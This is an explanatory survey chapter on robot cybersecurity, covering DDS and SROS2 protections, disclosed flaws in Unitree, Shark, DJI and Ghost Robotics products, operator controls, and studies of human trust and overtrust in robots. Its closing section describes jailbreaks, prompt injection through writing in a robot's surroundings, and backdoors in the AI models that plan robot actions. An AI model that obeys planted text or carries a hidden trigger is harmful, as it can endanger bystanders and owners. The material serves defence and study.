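This openness did little harm on a laboratory network that only colleagues used. But by 2021 ROS worked with about 170 robots or series of robots, including industrial arms, and a master that answered requests from the internet gave the same powers to anyone. The problem was hard to fix later because ROS had separate implementations in several programming languages, and changing how nodes communicate would have affected all of them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason the developers were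 reluctant to make such a change.

ROS 2 programs announce themselves on the network and find one another through DDS, without a master. Any program on the network can still join unless a developer turns on the security extension.

*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes a vulnerability that resulted from this openness in the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that uses DDS. The Go2 can run small programs that its owner assembles from ready-made blocks in a phone app. Version 1.1.7 of its software accepted messages for this feature without authenticating the sender, and ran the programs with full control of the robot's computer. The robot lacked three controls: sender authentication, a permission for the DDS topic carrying these messages, and a restricted account for running owners' programs.

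A second flaw, in version 1.1.11, also let someone take control of the robot by altering the programs stored in the phone app. Encrypting the connection would not have prevented this, because the altered program came from the owner's phone. A restricted account would have limited the damage from both flaws.

### DDS Security, step by step

DDS Security is the extension that adds identities, permissions and encryption to DDS. SROS2 is a set of tools that creates the necessary keys and files for a ROS 2 robot. Setting up a robot and exchanging a first message takes six steps:

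1. The developer creates a certificate authority, which is a pair of keys. The private key signs documents, and every program on the robot has the public key to check the signatures.
2. SROS2 creates a private key and an identity certificate for each participant. A participant is usually one running process, which may contain several nodes. The certificate links its name to its public key, and the authority signs it.
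3. The developer lists the topics that each participant may publish or subscribe to, and the authority signs the list. A participant can't give itself more permissions, because any change would invalidate the signature.
4. The authority also signs a set of general rules. These determine whether programs without a certificate may join and which messages need encryption.
5. When two participants meet, they exchange certificates. Each signs a fresh random number from the other to prove that it holds the right private key. They then agree on a shared secret and use it to exchange keys for their messages.
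6. The sender encrypts each message and attaches an authentication code, which it calculates from the message and a key. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the codes differ.

Zhu and colleagues explain why this kind of design uses two types of cryptography. Checking a certificate takes a lot of computation, and checking one for every message could slow the robot considerably. It is much faster to check the certificate once, agree on a secret and use that secret for later messages.

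They also suggest that confidentiality may matter least for a robot's internal messages, since anyone in the room can see where an arm has moved. This reasoning is sound for commands, which often need an authentication code more than encryption, but it doesn't apply to camera images or recorded speech.

### One robot's permissions

An authenticated program may still send messages it shouldn't. Zhu and colleagues point out that proving a device published on a topic doesn't prove it is qualified to do so.

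Suppose a wheeled robot has a camera program, a navigation program and a base controller that turns the wheels. The signed lists permit only the following actions. The camera program may publish images and receive camera settings. The navigation program may receive images and a map, and publish velocity commands. The base controller may receive velocity commands and publish wheel positions.

An intruder now exploits a programming error to take over the camera program. The intruder can use the program's genuine certificate, so the other programs still recognise it as the camera program. But when the compromised program offers to publish velocity commands, the base controller's DDS software checks the signed list, finds no such permission and ignores the offer. The navigation program can still drive the robot.

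The intruder can still send false images, because the camera program is allowed to publish images. If the navigation program relies on them, it may steer the robot into a wall with commands that pass every check. An intruder who takes over the navigation program doesn't need false images. DDS permissions apply to topics, not to the values sent on them, so a program allowed to set a speed of 0.5 metres per second can also set it to 5 metres per second.

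Surve and colleagues argue that every interface in a humanoid should control who can communicate and what they can send, check that each message is within safe bounds, and keep a record for audit. DDS Security controls who can communicate and what they can send, and it can log security events. It does not check safe bounds, so another check, preferably in the base controller, has to limit speed.

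Developers can also undo this separation by accident. In ROS 2, they often put several nodes into one process so that the nodes can exchange large images quickly. If the camera and navigation nodes share a process, they normally share an identity too, so an intruder in the camera code gets permission to drive the robot. Any node that handles untrusted data should run in a separate process from nodes that can move the robot, even if this is somewhat slower.

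SROS2 can draft a permission list by observing which topics a running robot uses. This saves work, but the draft will include any debugging tool that was connected and leave out messages the robot sends only in rare situations. A robot tested only on clear floors might then be unable to send its fall warning when it first trips. Someone who knows the robot should check the draft against its emergency procedures.

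### What encryption costs

The overhead depends on the number of participants and on the number and size of their messages. At start-up, every pair of participants that communicates has to complete the identity check, so 20 participants that all communicate with one another need 190 checks. The checks lengthen start-up but aren't repeated for each message.

A velocity command of six numbers takes 48 bytes. A 16-byte authentication code increases that by a third, but encrypting so little data takes hardly any time, and most of the delay comes from the fixed work of handling a message. An uncompressed colour image of 1280 by 720 pixels takes about 2.8 million bytes, so the authentication code adds almost nothing to its size, and the time spent on encryption matters more. If a processor core could encrypt 500 million bytes per second, each image would take about 5.5 milliseconds, and 30 images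 per second would use 17% of that core. Every program that receives the images would also have to decrypt them.

The 500 million is an assumption, and the real figure varies greatly between processors. Many PC chips have special instructions for encryption, which a cheap single-board computer may lack. Programs on one computer can often pass images through shared memory, but they may not be able to when encryption is on. A measurement is therefore useful only if it states the processor, the message size, the DDS software, the number of receivers and whether the messages crossed a cable or Wi-Fi. It should also report how long the slowest messages took, because an average can hide missed deadlines like those in Langella and colleagues' tests on the Panda arm.

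The acceptable delay depends on which messages the developer encrypts. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* considers 50 to 200 milliseconds acceptable for commands from a handheld controller, but also warns that a delay of 50 milliseconds can make a four-legged robot miss a step on the stairs and fall. Both can be true if the robot balances by itself and the operator only tells it where to go. The balancing loop runs 100 to 1,000 times per second, so each pass has 1 to 10 milliseconds.

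A developer can therefore encrypt the operator's commands and video with little risk to the robot's balance. Encryption might slow the balancing loop, which is the robot's fastest, but that doesn't justify leaving the whole robot unprotected. Inside that loop, it is better to add only authentication codes, or to keep the loop on a separate bus that no outside program can reach.

### Replayed messages and stolen credentials

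An attacker can record a valid message and send it again. Designers can easily overlook this, as Zhu and colleagues' sketch of a protocol for the first ROS shows. The caller picks a random number and sends it with an encrypted request, and the receiver treats correct decryption as proof of who is calling. A copy of the request would also decrypt correctly, so the receiver would accept it. To prevent this, the receiver would have to choose the random number itself or remember the numbers it had already seen. The sketch includes neither safeguard, but Zhu and colleagues say it needs more detail before anyone builds it.

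DDS numbers its messages, so a receiver can discard one that it has already seen. But DDS Security lets a designer protect only the content of a message and leave the header, which includes the number, open to change. An attacker might then resend old content under a new number. Designers should protect the header of any message that can move the robot. The receiver still has to check each message's age.

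Stolen credentials are harder to deal with, because an intruder who copies the navigation program's private key can impersonate that program from another computer with valid signatures. Each robot should have its own keys, stored in a protected chip, as with the keys for the maker's cloud.

The authority's private key needs even more care, because whoever has it can create new identities with any permissions. SROS2 keeps its keys and files in one folder, so a developer in a hurry may copy the whole folder, including this key, to the robot. The robot needs only its own programs' keys and the authority's public certificate.

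Old permissions can also remain usable after they are replaced. Suppose a maker discovers that a diagnostic program shouldn't be able to drive the robot and signs a narrower list of permissions. The earlier list still has a valid signature, so an intruder who kept a copy may be able to use it until it expires. Short expiry dates limit this risk, but somebody has to renew the documents on time. If nobody does, the robot's programs may refuse to communicate with one another, which would stop the robot from working even though nobody attacked it.

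Leaving SROS2 in permissive mode is another easy mistake. In this mode, a program that can't find its keys starts without protection, while in enforcing mode it doesn't start at all. Permissive mode is convenient during development, but if a robot ships in that mode, some of its programs may communicate without protection and nobody may notice.

These weaknesses are not a good reason to leave DDS Security off. The survey of four-legged robots rates communication protections as ready for field use, and most defences for cameras and operators as still experimental. About a third of the 89 papers that Surve and colleagues reviewed dealt with ROS and DDS security, making it one of the most studied topics. The Go2 accepted programs from unauthenticated senders even though the remedy had been available for years.

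### Separating the networks

DDS Security protects messages between programs that use DDS. A robot usually also has a web page for settings, a video service and a remote login, and authentication for one doesn't automatically cover the others. Network separation limits which devices can reach these services.

A sensible arrangement is to put the motors and safety controller on one network and the main computer's outside connections on another, and to keep visitors' devices off both. A firewall between the two networks lets through only the messages the robot needs. The MiR-100 transport robot lacked such a firewall.

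ROS 2 robots with different domain numbers ignore each other's messages, which is useful when several share a laboratory. This separation provides no protection against an intruder, who can choose the same number.

The Vision 60, a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics makes for armed forces and security teams, shows why a private network isn't enough. Modern Robotics & A.I. summarises an advisory from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, on three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's controller app. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without logging in, watch its cameras, steer it and trigger the emergency stop. A modified app could join a session without the operator noticing. An attacker positioned between the operator and the robot could cut the operator off and keep them from regaining control. The advisory listed no fix.

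The designers seem to have treated access to the Wi-Fi network as permission to operate the robot. A login would address the first flaw. For the second, the robot should accept commands from one controller at a time and show the operator which other devices are connected. The third needs authentication in both directions, so that the controller and robot can each detect an impostor. The robot also needs a safe state to enter when it loses contact with its operator, because authentication can't prevent radio jamming.

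Firewalls commonly block connections from outside but allow those that a device opens itself. The survey of four-legged robots reports that Unitree's robots kept a connection open to the maker's servers through a service called CloudSail, which could have given outsiders a way in without the operator's knowledge. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* also reports persistent connections on the G1. An owner who wants to isolate a robot has to restrict outgoing traffic too, which may cut off remote support or updates.

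Modern Robotics & A.I. recommends that households put smart devices on a separate Wi-Fi network. This keeps an intruder on a robot vacuum away from the family's laptops. It doesn't protect the vacuum from its maker's cloud service, because the vacuum has to connect to that service to receive remote commands.

### Bluetooth set-up and the Unitree G1 EDU

A new robot needs a password to join a Wi-Fi network, but most robots have no keyboard, so many makers let a phone send the password over Bluetooth. Set-up is a weak point because the robot has to accept this connection before it has a record of its owner.

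Several controls can protect a robot's set-up process. The robot can accept set-up messages only for a few minutes after someone presses a button on its body. The phone can ask for a code that is unique to each robot and printed under a cover. The program that receives the password can run in a restricted account, since it does not need to control the legs.

In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of four Unitree models, the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. According to IEEE RAS, an attacker could take complete control of a robot, which could then attack others within Bluetooth range. Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* says that Unitree acknowledged the flaws and began to address them. It also cites a report that the underlying authentication design remained in robots on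 sale.

A laboratory at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) said a Bluetooth flaw did not affect its Unitree research robot because the laboratory doesn't use Bluetooth. But the robot is protected only if its Bluetooth radio is off, because an unused radio may still respond to a stranger's device. Turning off an unused radio is one of the easiest controls to apply.

The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes two attacks on the G1 EDU, the version of the humanoid for research and teaching. One starts from a nearby network and takes over the computer that controls the robot's movement. The other, the Bluetooth takeover that Laflamme published on 27 August 2026, reaches the same computer, but several controls had to fail for it to work.

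The robot accepted the first set-up message without Bluetooth pairing, but it protected the contents of that exchange and required a key specific to the robot for later steps. Unitree's cloud gave that key to anyone with a valid Unitree account, without checking who owned the robot. With the key, an attacker could reach the program that handles Wi-Fi passwords. That program contained a memory error and ran with full privileges, so the attacker could use the error to take control of the computer.

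INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) classifies the Bluetooth flaw as missing authentication for a critical function, and describes an attacker without credentials. This fits the first Bluetooth message but not the cloud service, which authenticated users but didn't check what they were entitled to. A maker that read only the classification might add Bluetooth pairing and overlook the flaw in the cloud service. Pairing would probably have made the attack harder, but the service would still have given users the keys to other people's robots.

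According to Laflamme, the ownership check that Unitree added in July 2026 stopped the attack as demonstrated. But The Hacker News notes that the route remained open to anyone who already had a robot's key. To stop anyone who had collected keys before July, Unitree would have to replace the keys or fix the robot's own software.

On 28 August, The Hacker News could not find a fixed firmware version in Unitree's public guidance. Modern Robotics & A.I. later reported that, according to Laflamme, Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. The update reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme had not tested it. Owners should install it, although the evidence that it works is weaker than the evidence for the cloud fix.

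Laflamme said the attack could spread from one G1 to another. The test used two robots in one room, so it showed that the attack could spread, but not how far it would spread among robots in different buildings with different software.

### Shark vacuums and the missing limit

Shark's robot vacuums exchange messages with a cloud service on Amazon Web Services (AWS) through named topics, like those in ROS. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares these topics to private inboxes, one for each vacuum. Each vacuum proves its identity with a certificate, and the cloud's rules should let it use only its own inbox.

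The researcher tokay0 took apart a Shark vacuum and extracted its certificate through a debug connection. The certificate's permissions allowed it to read and send messages for any Shark device in the same AWS region, one of the geographical areas into which Amazon divides its data centres. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that tokay0 tested this on a second vacuum bought for the purpose and gained remote control of it. On models with the necessary hardware, an intruder could watch the camera and copy the map of the home. An intruder could also read the Wi-Fi password, which was unencrypted.

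The certificate correctly proved that the messages came from a real Shark vacuum or from someone holding that vacuum's key. In an interview for *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026), Edwin Shuttleworth of the security company Finite State called the flaw "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure".

Authorisation in a fleet must cover both what an authenticated user or device may do and which robots they may do it to. Unitree's service identified the customer requesting a key, and Shark's identified the vacuum sending a command, but neither checked whether the requester was authorised for the robot in question. Longer passwords or stronger encryption would not have helped in either case, because the attacker did not need to impersonate the victim.

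Shuttleworth lists other weaknesses that made the attack possible. Poor boot and debug protection let tokay0 extract the certificate, and the vacuums could run commands sent from the cloud with few restrictions. Each weakness might look minor if tested separately. A firmware tester might conclude that an attacker who opens up a vacuum can control only that one, while a cloud tester might assume that nobody can get a vacuum's certificate.

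The number of vulnerable vacuums is uncertain. During 24 hours in one region, tokay0 saw 1,517,605 serial numbers, and 673,816 of those devices (44%) sent a reply associated with the command feature. Rogerson says the devices responded to a "command probe", which suggests that tokay0 contacted each of them, but Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) says that tokay0 only observed their normal traffic with the cloud. The 673,816 vacuums probably had the feature, but this is not a count of hacked vacuums, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

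SharkNinja had plenty of time to fix the flaw that tokay0 reported. *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (James, 2026) and Vacuum Wars both date the report to March 2026, so Malwarebytes' statement in July that more than six months had passed appears to be wrong. CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution* says tokay0 asked for a CVE number after the usual 90 days had passed. The flaw still had no CVE number when Vacuum Wars first wrote about it. SharkNinja fixed the flaw on 20 July, three days after Malwarebytes and James described it as unpatched, and said it had "completely addressed the identified vulnerability".

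Changing the cloud's permissions doesn't remove the debug connection or the command feature from vacuums that people already own. If another mistake in the cloud gives an outsider access, those weaknesses could become exploitable again.

### How one error reaches a whole fleet

Through the cloud, an attacker has to open only one vacuum and can then repeat the same command with different serial numbers. Without the cloud, the attacker would have to visit each vacuum. If each one took ten minutes, taking over 673,816 of them by hand would require almost 13 years of uninterrupted work.

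A maker writes one set of cloud rules for every robot it sells. A factory that leaves out a screw may notice the fault in one batch, but if the maker leaves a limit out of a cloud rule, the mistake affects every robot as soon as the rule is turned on, and they will all seem to work normally.

Several makers have made the same mistake. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer a DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller. The security token that was supposed to prove ownership of one vacuum gave access to thousands. DJI issued automatic patches, according to *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access* (Tatar, 2026). In a talk, according to an abstract published by the Chaos Computer Club, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao present a cloud flaw that let them take over any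 Unitree G1 humanoid connected to the internet. Such a flaw is more dangerous in a humanoid than in a vacuum, because a humanoid can fall on someone.

A maker can test for the mistake with two robots and two customer accounts. The tester signs in as the first customer and tries to read, change and move the second customer's robot, then repeats the test with the first robot's certificate. Every attempt should fail. The test needs no special expertise and would probably have exposed the Unitree, Shark and DJI flaws before the products went on sale.

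Other controls limit the damage if a flaw gets through. Shark's exposure stayed within one AWS region because Amazon keeps its regions separate, and a maker can divide its fleet into much smaller groups with separate permissions. It can also limit how fast commands go out. In a fleet of 10,000 robots, a rule that no new command may reach more than 100 in the first hour would give staff time to notice a problem. The service should also raise an alarm when one certificate uses many serial numbers, since a real vacuum has only one.

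An emergency stop for the whole fleet is a difficult exception. A maker that discovers its robots are hurting people can't wait for a gradual rollout, but someone who stole the authority to send the stop could halt every robot at once, including some that are blocking a corridor or carrying a load. The maker could require two employees to approve the command, and each robot could respond by going to its own safe state instead of cutting its power.

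The robot should enforce its most important limits itself. A cloud service may send a robot to the kitchen, but it does not need permission to raise the robot's speed limit, turn off its obstacle sensors or run arbitrary programs on it. If the robot rejects such commands from every sender, an error in the cloud can still expose private data and interrupt the robot's work, but it is much less likely to injure anyone.

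## Controls where people and robots interact

A robot that enforces its own limits still has to decide whose commands to follow within them. It does this at the human-robot interface, the control layer through which people command the robot and check what it is doing. This layer includes operator apps, handheld controllers, displays, voice, gestures and touch. It also has to work for bystanders. For example, a visitor in a corridor has no account and never agreed to use the robot, but may be the first to notice that the robot has trapped someone's hand.

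Haskard and colleagues name the layer where people and robots interact but don't list controls for it. Robot makers can borrow most of these controls from factories and ordinary computing, with some changes for machines that move.

### Who gives the orders

Operator authentication should identify a person as well as a device. If everyone on a shift uses the same PIN, the owner can't tell from the log who drove the robot into a door, or withdraw one person's access without giving everyone else a new PIN. If logging in is slow, busy staff will leave the controller unlocked. Tapping a badge is quicker, and the robot can require another tap before riskier actions, such as raising the speed limit.

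Voices and gestures are poor proof of identity. A spoken command may come from a television, a recording or an AI imitation of the owner. A robot can let anyone ask the way to the lift but accept commands that might hurt someone or open a locked door only from a logged-in device. It can also let somebody push its arm aside without treating the push as permission to start a new task.

Only one person at a time should control a robot. If two operators send speed commands, neither can predict what the robot will do. The robot can record who has control and reject movement commands from everyone else. To take over, a second operator sends a request, the current operator accepts it, and the robot stops before control switches.

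The robot also needs a rule for when whoever holds control stops responding. For example, the controller might have to renew its claim every second and lose it after three seconds without a renewal. A much shorter limit would cut the operator off at every weak patch of Wi-Fi, while a much longer one would mean nobody could steer the robot until the claim expired.

This arrangement is dangerous without authentication, because an intruder who connects first becomes the holder and shuts the owner out. Even with authentication, an intruder may use a stolen login. The owner therefore needs a way to regain control that doesn't depend on the network, such as a key switch on the robot's body that ends every remote session.

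Before carrying out a dangerous command, such as switching off obstacle detection, the robot should ask for confirmation and state what the command will do and which robot it will affect. An operator with ten robots on one screen can easily pick the wrong one. The confirmation should come by a different route from the command, perhaps through a button on the robot, because malicious software on a tablet could otherwise confirm its own command. People soon learn to approve frequent requests without reading them, so designers should reserve confirmation for commands that increase the danger.

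Operators also need an accurate status display. On the ABB arm that Quarta and colleagues tested, altered software showed the motors as off while they were on. A lamp connected directly to the motors' power supply is much harder to falsify than a screen. The screen can still show who holds control, which other devices are connected and how old its information is. If the connection drops, the screen should show "unknown" instead of the last reading, since a robot that was still five seconds ago may now be moving.

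### Stopping and restarting

Anyone beside a robot should be able to stop it without logging in. An unnecessary stop usually just causes a delay, but somebody may be injured if the robot ignores a genuine stop request because the person has no account. Pranksters will sometimes misuse the button. The owner can respond by alerting staff, but should not lock the button.

This reasoning applies only to people who are physically present. Someone who sends a stop command over a network may not see what the robot is carrying, and could stop a hundred robots at once. Remote stops therefore need authentication, although an operator who has already logged in shouldn't have to log in again.

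Mistakenly restarting a robot can injure the person the stop protected, such as a technician reaching under the arm or a child sitting in front of the wheels. Only an authorised person who can see the whole area should restart the robot. Releasing the stop button should only allow that person to give a separate start command, and should not itself cause movement. The robot's cameras are a weak substitute for being there, particularly after an attack that may have falsified their images.

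### The Vision 60 advisories

Ghost Robotics' four-legged Vision 60 robot lacked several of these controls. It required no login, let a second controller join unnoticed and let an attacker shut the operator out. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), published by the Spanish agency INCIBE on 27 July, credits Víctor Manuel Charro García, Adrián Campazas Vega and Claudia Álvarez Aparicio with discovering the three flaws. INCIBE rates all three as high severity and lists no known exploitation.

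The missing login scored 8.7 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. It let strangers control the robot's LiDAR, satellite positioning, steering and emergency stop. The stop was remote, so leaving it without a login did not help a person standing beside the robot, and it let a stranger halt the machine at a bad moment.

The flaw that let a second controller connect unnoticed scored 7.7. An intruder using a modified app could watch live video and partly interact with the robot. Limiting control to one user at a time would have blocked the intruder's commands, but protecting the video also required the robot to authenticate viewers. The score is lower only because the attack is harder to carry out; INCIBE rates the possible harm the same. For a security team, an intruder who secretly watches the video and learns its patrol routes may be worse than a robot that stops.

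The flaw that let an attacker shut the operator out also scored 8.7. The robot did not cryptographically check who sent a message or whether anyone had changed it. A single-holder rule alone might have made the lockout worse, because the robot would have protected the attacker's session.

All three attacks require access to the robot's local network, which would be a useful barrier if the network were well protected. But nine months earlier, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) described several ways past it in version 0.27.2. The sockets on the robot's body accepted devices without authentication, and the app contained login details for the Wi-Fi. The robot also accepted commands from an impostor's control station, over Wi-Fi or the mobile phone network. The advisories don't establish whether later versions kept these flaws, but in both years the robot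 failed to authenticate control messages.

INCIBE lists no solution for either group of flaws, and Ghost Robotics doesn't appear to have announced one, though it may have given customers a fix privately. Owners should ask the company which software version fixes each flaw, then test that it does. Until they have confirmed a fix, they should restrict who can come within range of the robot's Wi-Fi or reach its sockets.

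### Trust and trustworthiness

Better operator controls would make the Vision 60 harder to hijack. Haskard and colleagues suggest that security controls may also make people trust robots more. Whether that would happen with the Vision 60 depends partly on what "trust" means.

Many researchers follow Lee and See, who define trust as the attitude that another agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Wagner and Arkin define it as a belief that the other party will act to reduce the risk a person takes by relying on it. Booth, Tompkin and colleagues prefer Wagner and Arkin's definition in *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), their study of building security. Lee and See's definition fits machines that help people with their own goals, but the robot in this study was trying to get through a locked door.

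Trustworthiness is a property of the robot and the people who run it, regardless of what anyone believes about them. *Exploring the Situated Vulnerabilities of Robots* (Hannibal and Weiss, 2022) describes a view in which a robot's performance determines its trustworthiness and helps establish whether people are justified in trusting it. For secure robotics, performance has to include what the robot does during an attack.

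A robot can also deserve trust for one job and not another, for example if it carries trays reliably but leaks the conversations it hears. *Human-AI Security Trust in Smart Home Robots and Its Influencing Factors* (You, Qi and colleagues, 2025) proposes "security trust" as a separate dimension and develops a questionnaire to measure it.

*The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) calls trust "distrust" when it falls short of what the technology can do and "overtrust" when it exceeds that. Booth and colleagues instead define overtrust as the belief that a robot will not deceive a person or put them at risk. Their definition suits a hijacked robot better, because hijacking may leave the robot's capabilities unchanged.

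### How people respond to an attack

Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023), in *Under pressure*, recruited 38 people for a driving-simulator study, which 37 completed. Each made three trips, doing a word-search puzzle while the car drove itself on the motorway. On one trip nothing went wrong, and on another the turn signals failed without warning. On the remaining trip, a message with the driver's name appeared on the dashboard and demanded £200 in Bitcoin for their encrypted personal data. The attack did not affect how the car drove.

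Questionnaire trust scores did not differ significantly between the trips. After the ransom demand, nine drivers took over the steering and 24 did not, while the software lost the data for the others. Six took over after the signals failed, and nobody did on the normal trip. According to the paper's abstract, drivers took over more often after the ransom demand than after the signal failure, but the difference between nine and six was not statistically significant. The puzzle results are better evidence of an effect, since 24 drivers returned to the puzzle after the ransom demand, compared with 32 after the signal failure.

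One driver took over and crashed about four seconds after the message appeared. The drivers who let the car keep driving made the safer choice in this experiment, but they could not know that the attack had not reached the steering. A status display would have helped them only if the attacker couldn't alter it.

*Simulated robotic device malfunctions resembling malicious cyberattacks impact human perception of trust* (Abd, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which ten able-bodied people moved an object with a prosthetic arm that responded to their muscle signals. The simulated attack reversed the arm's control signals. Participants reported less trust and satisfaction, but their ratings recovered once the arm worked properly again. The results were similar in a parallel experiment, in which 20 people judged a robot assistant that made deliveries.

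Morgan and colleagues write that a breach can erode trust immediately and "possibly permanently". Neither experiment supports the idea of permanent damage, but both were short simulations in which nobody lost money or got hurt. A family that discovers a stranger has been watching them through their robot may react differently.

Rapid recovery of trust in a robot can be a problem. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which people watched videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, then bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. A success straight after a failure had the same effect on perceived reliability as a success with no failure before it. That response is fairly reasonable for a gripper that sometimes drops things. After a break-in, though, normal movement is little evidence that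 the robot is secure, because an intruder may still have access and be waiting.

A robot's manner can affect trust too, although the evidence conflicts. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), people searched for symbols with a robot dog, then saw its recommended answers before solving puzzles. They trusted an attentive dog that performed poorly about as much as a competent one. But in experiments reported in *Politeness cannot make up for robots’ errors*, good manners did not compensate for mistakes.

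Expressive behaviour may even backfire when a robot makes errors. Yigit Topoglu, Frank Krueger and colleagues studied 50 people who talked and made decisions with Pepper, a humanoid robot. According to the researchers' account on Robohub, Pepper's errors made people more suspicious, especially when it used gestures and eye contact.

### When people trust robots too much

Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot labelled as an emergency guide lead 42 volunteers to a meeting room. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. An experimenter told several others that it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm, and the robot pointed towards a back exit instead of the marked door the volunteers had entered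 through.

All participants in this emergency test (26, according to Booth and colleagues) followed the robot. They questioned its directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and some still followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. They may have assumed that a university wouldn't put them in real danger, so the result probably overstates how readily people would follow a robot in a fire. It still suggests that users can't be relied on to abandon a robot that has behaved strangely.

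Booth and colleagues tested overtrust outside the laboratory. They placed a small wheeled robot, steered by a hidden operator, at the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories and had it ask people to let it in. The study included 108 participants. When the robot was plain, 3 of 16 people who were alone let it in, compared with 10 of 14 groups. When it carried a box of cookies and the logo of an invented delivery company, 16 of 21 people who were alone let it in. Signs at the doors warned against admitting strangers, and students had received an email about thieves less than a week before the study.

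Booth and colleagues count each admission as overtrust, but their interviews make this doubtful. Of the 15 individuals and groups who identified the robot as a possible bomb, 13 helped it anyway, so they can hardly have firmly believed it was harmless. Politeness or curiosity may explain some of their behaviour. People also hold doors for other people. The paper cites a 1999 report in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts.

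Whatever the motive, the building was no longer secure. A building owner can give genuine robots electronic passes and tell residents never to open a door for a robot, so that nobody has to decide from a logo whether a robot is genuine.

An intruder could also exploit people's trust in a robot they already know. In *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*, Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018) had a humanoid called iCub ask people private questions, give them reliable clues in a treasure hunt, and then encourage them to gamble their winnings. People disclosed sensitive information and gambled as the robot suggested. Limits on the robot's motors would not have protected them, because it used no force.

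Good experience with a robot can also make people careless. Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 people to imagine leaving a cat with a feeding robot during a four-week holiday. Each day, participants chose between an enjoyable safari and a dull drive to check on the cat. The robot worked almost perfectly until the fourth week, when it failed three days in a row. Before the failures, trust rose quickly and participants checked less often. A demonstration of the robot's skills and reports from other users had little or only temporary effect compared with participants' own experience.

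The scenario was imaginary, but someone who owns a robot with an undiscovered security flaw is in a similar position. A year of faultless cleaning is almost no evidence that a robot vacuum can resist an attack, because attackers may not have tried yet.

### A robot that looks secure

No study seems to have tested directly whether security controls raise trust in robots. Researchers would need to compare how much people trust the same robot when they use it with and without a working control, such as an operator login. They would also need a group whose login screen does nothing, to separate the effect of the control from the effect of its appearance.

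Even a positive result would not make greater trust a good aim. Suppose the maker of an office robot that carries parcels and confidential papers adds a PIN pad and a padlock symbol, and the staff's average trust rises from 5 to 8 out of 10. Anyone on the guest Wi-Fi can still open the robot's administration page and unlock its compartment. An intruder can now do more harm, because the staff trust the robot with papers they would previously have carried themselves.

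The maker then puts a proper login on the administration page. The staff never see that page, so their trust score stays at 8 even though the robot is much safer. A maker guided by trust scores would have added the PIN pad and left the page unprotected.

The aim should be calibrated trust. An owner could check this by comparing people's expectations with the results of a security test. If staff expect the robot to resist nine of ten agreed attacks but six succeed, they trust it too much. The owner should fix the flaws and, until then, tell staff what not to give the robot. The result applies only to those ten attacks, and a more skilled attacker might do better.

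Warnings may lose their effect over time, as demonstrations and reports did in Ullrich and colleagues' experiment. The interface can instead block some risky uses. For example, the office robot could refuse confidential papers while a security update is overdue, and explain why. Bystanders need protection that doesn't depend on trust, because someone who briefly meets a robot in a corridor can't find out how secure it is.

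## Controls on the AI model that chooses actions

An AI model that chooses a robot's actions needs its own controls, because an operator login only restricts who can command the robot through its app. The robot may also respond to a printed sign or a passer-by's remark, neither of which requires a login.

### How a model turns words into movement

In some robots, a language model works as a planner. Given a task such as serving an apple, it writes a list of steps in a fixed vocabulary: find the apple, pick it up, put it on the cutting board. Conventional software then calculates the movements for each step. A planner that also accepts images is a vision-language model (VLM), and can identify the apple in a photograph of the table.

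A vision-language-action (VLA) model outputs movements directly instead of a written list of steps, so its output is harder to check. A person or program can read a planner's list and notice a dangerous step before the robot moves, but a VLA model produces a series of numbers that are hard to interpret without calculating where the arm will go.

In either design, the operator's words and the camera image usually enter the same neural network. If the image contains writing, the model may treat the writing as part of its orders. It has learned to tell orders from descriptions more or less reliably, but no hard barrier separates them.

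### Attacks that use valid inputs

Haskard and colleagues' five layers do not cover attacks on the AI model that chooses a robot's actions. Controls on firmware, middleware and networks mostly check where a message came from and whether anyone has changed it, but an attack on the model can succeed even when no password or signature has been compromised. The model therefore needs a sixth layer of controls, which some other schemes already include.

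Controls on the AI model that chooses actions have to deal with four threats. Someone may word a dangerous request so that the model accepts it, which researchers call a jailbreak. Someone may plant instructions in the robot's surroundings, which UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) calls environmental indirect prompt injection. An attacker may train a hidden behaviour, or backdoor, into the model before the robot is sold. An attacker may also alter the sensor data so that the model responds sensibly to a situation that doesn't exist.

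Each threat needs different controls. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a robot's instructions, for example in its task queue, from sticking a notice on a wall or an appliance. Ordinary access controls can protect the queue, but they can't stop someone from posting a notice. The threats can overlap. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) describes writing on a wall that acts as both a planted instruction and a jailbreak, because the robot takes it for a legitimate task and it gets past the model's safety rules.

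### Harmful requests

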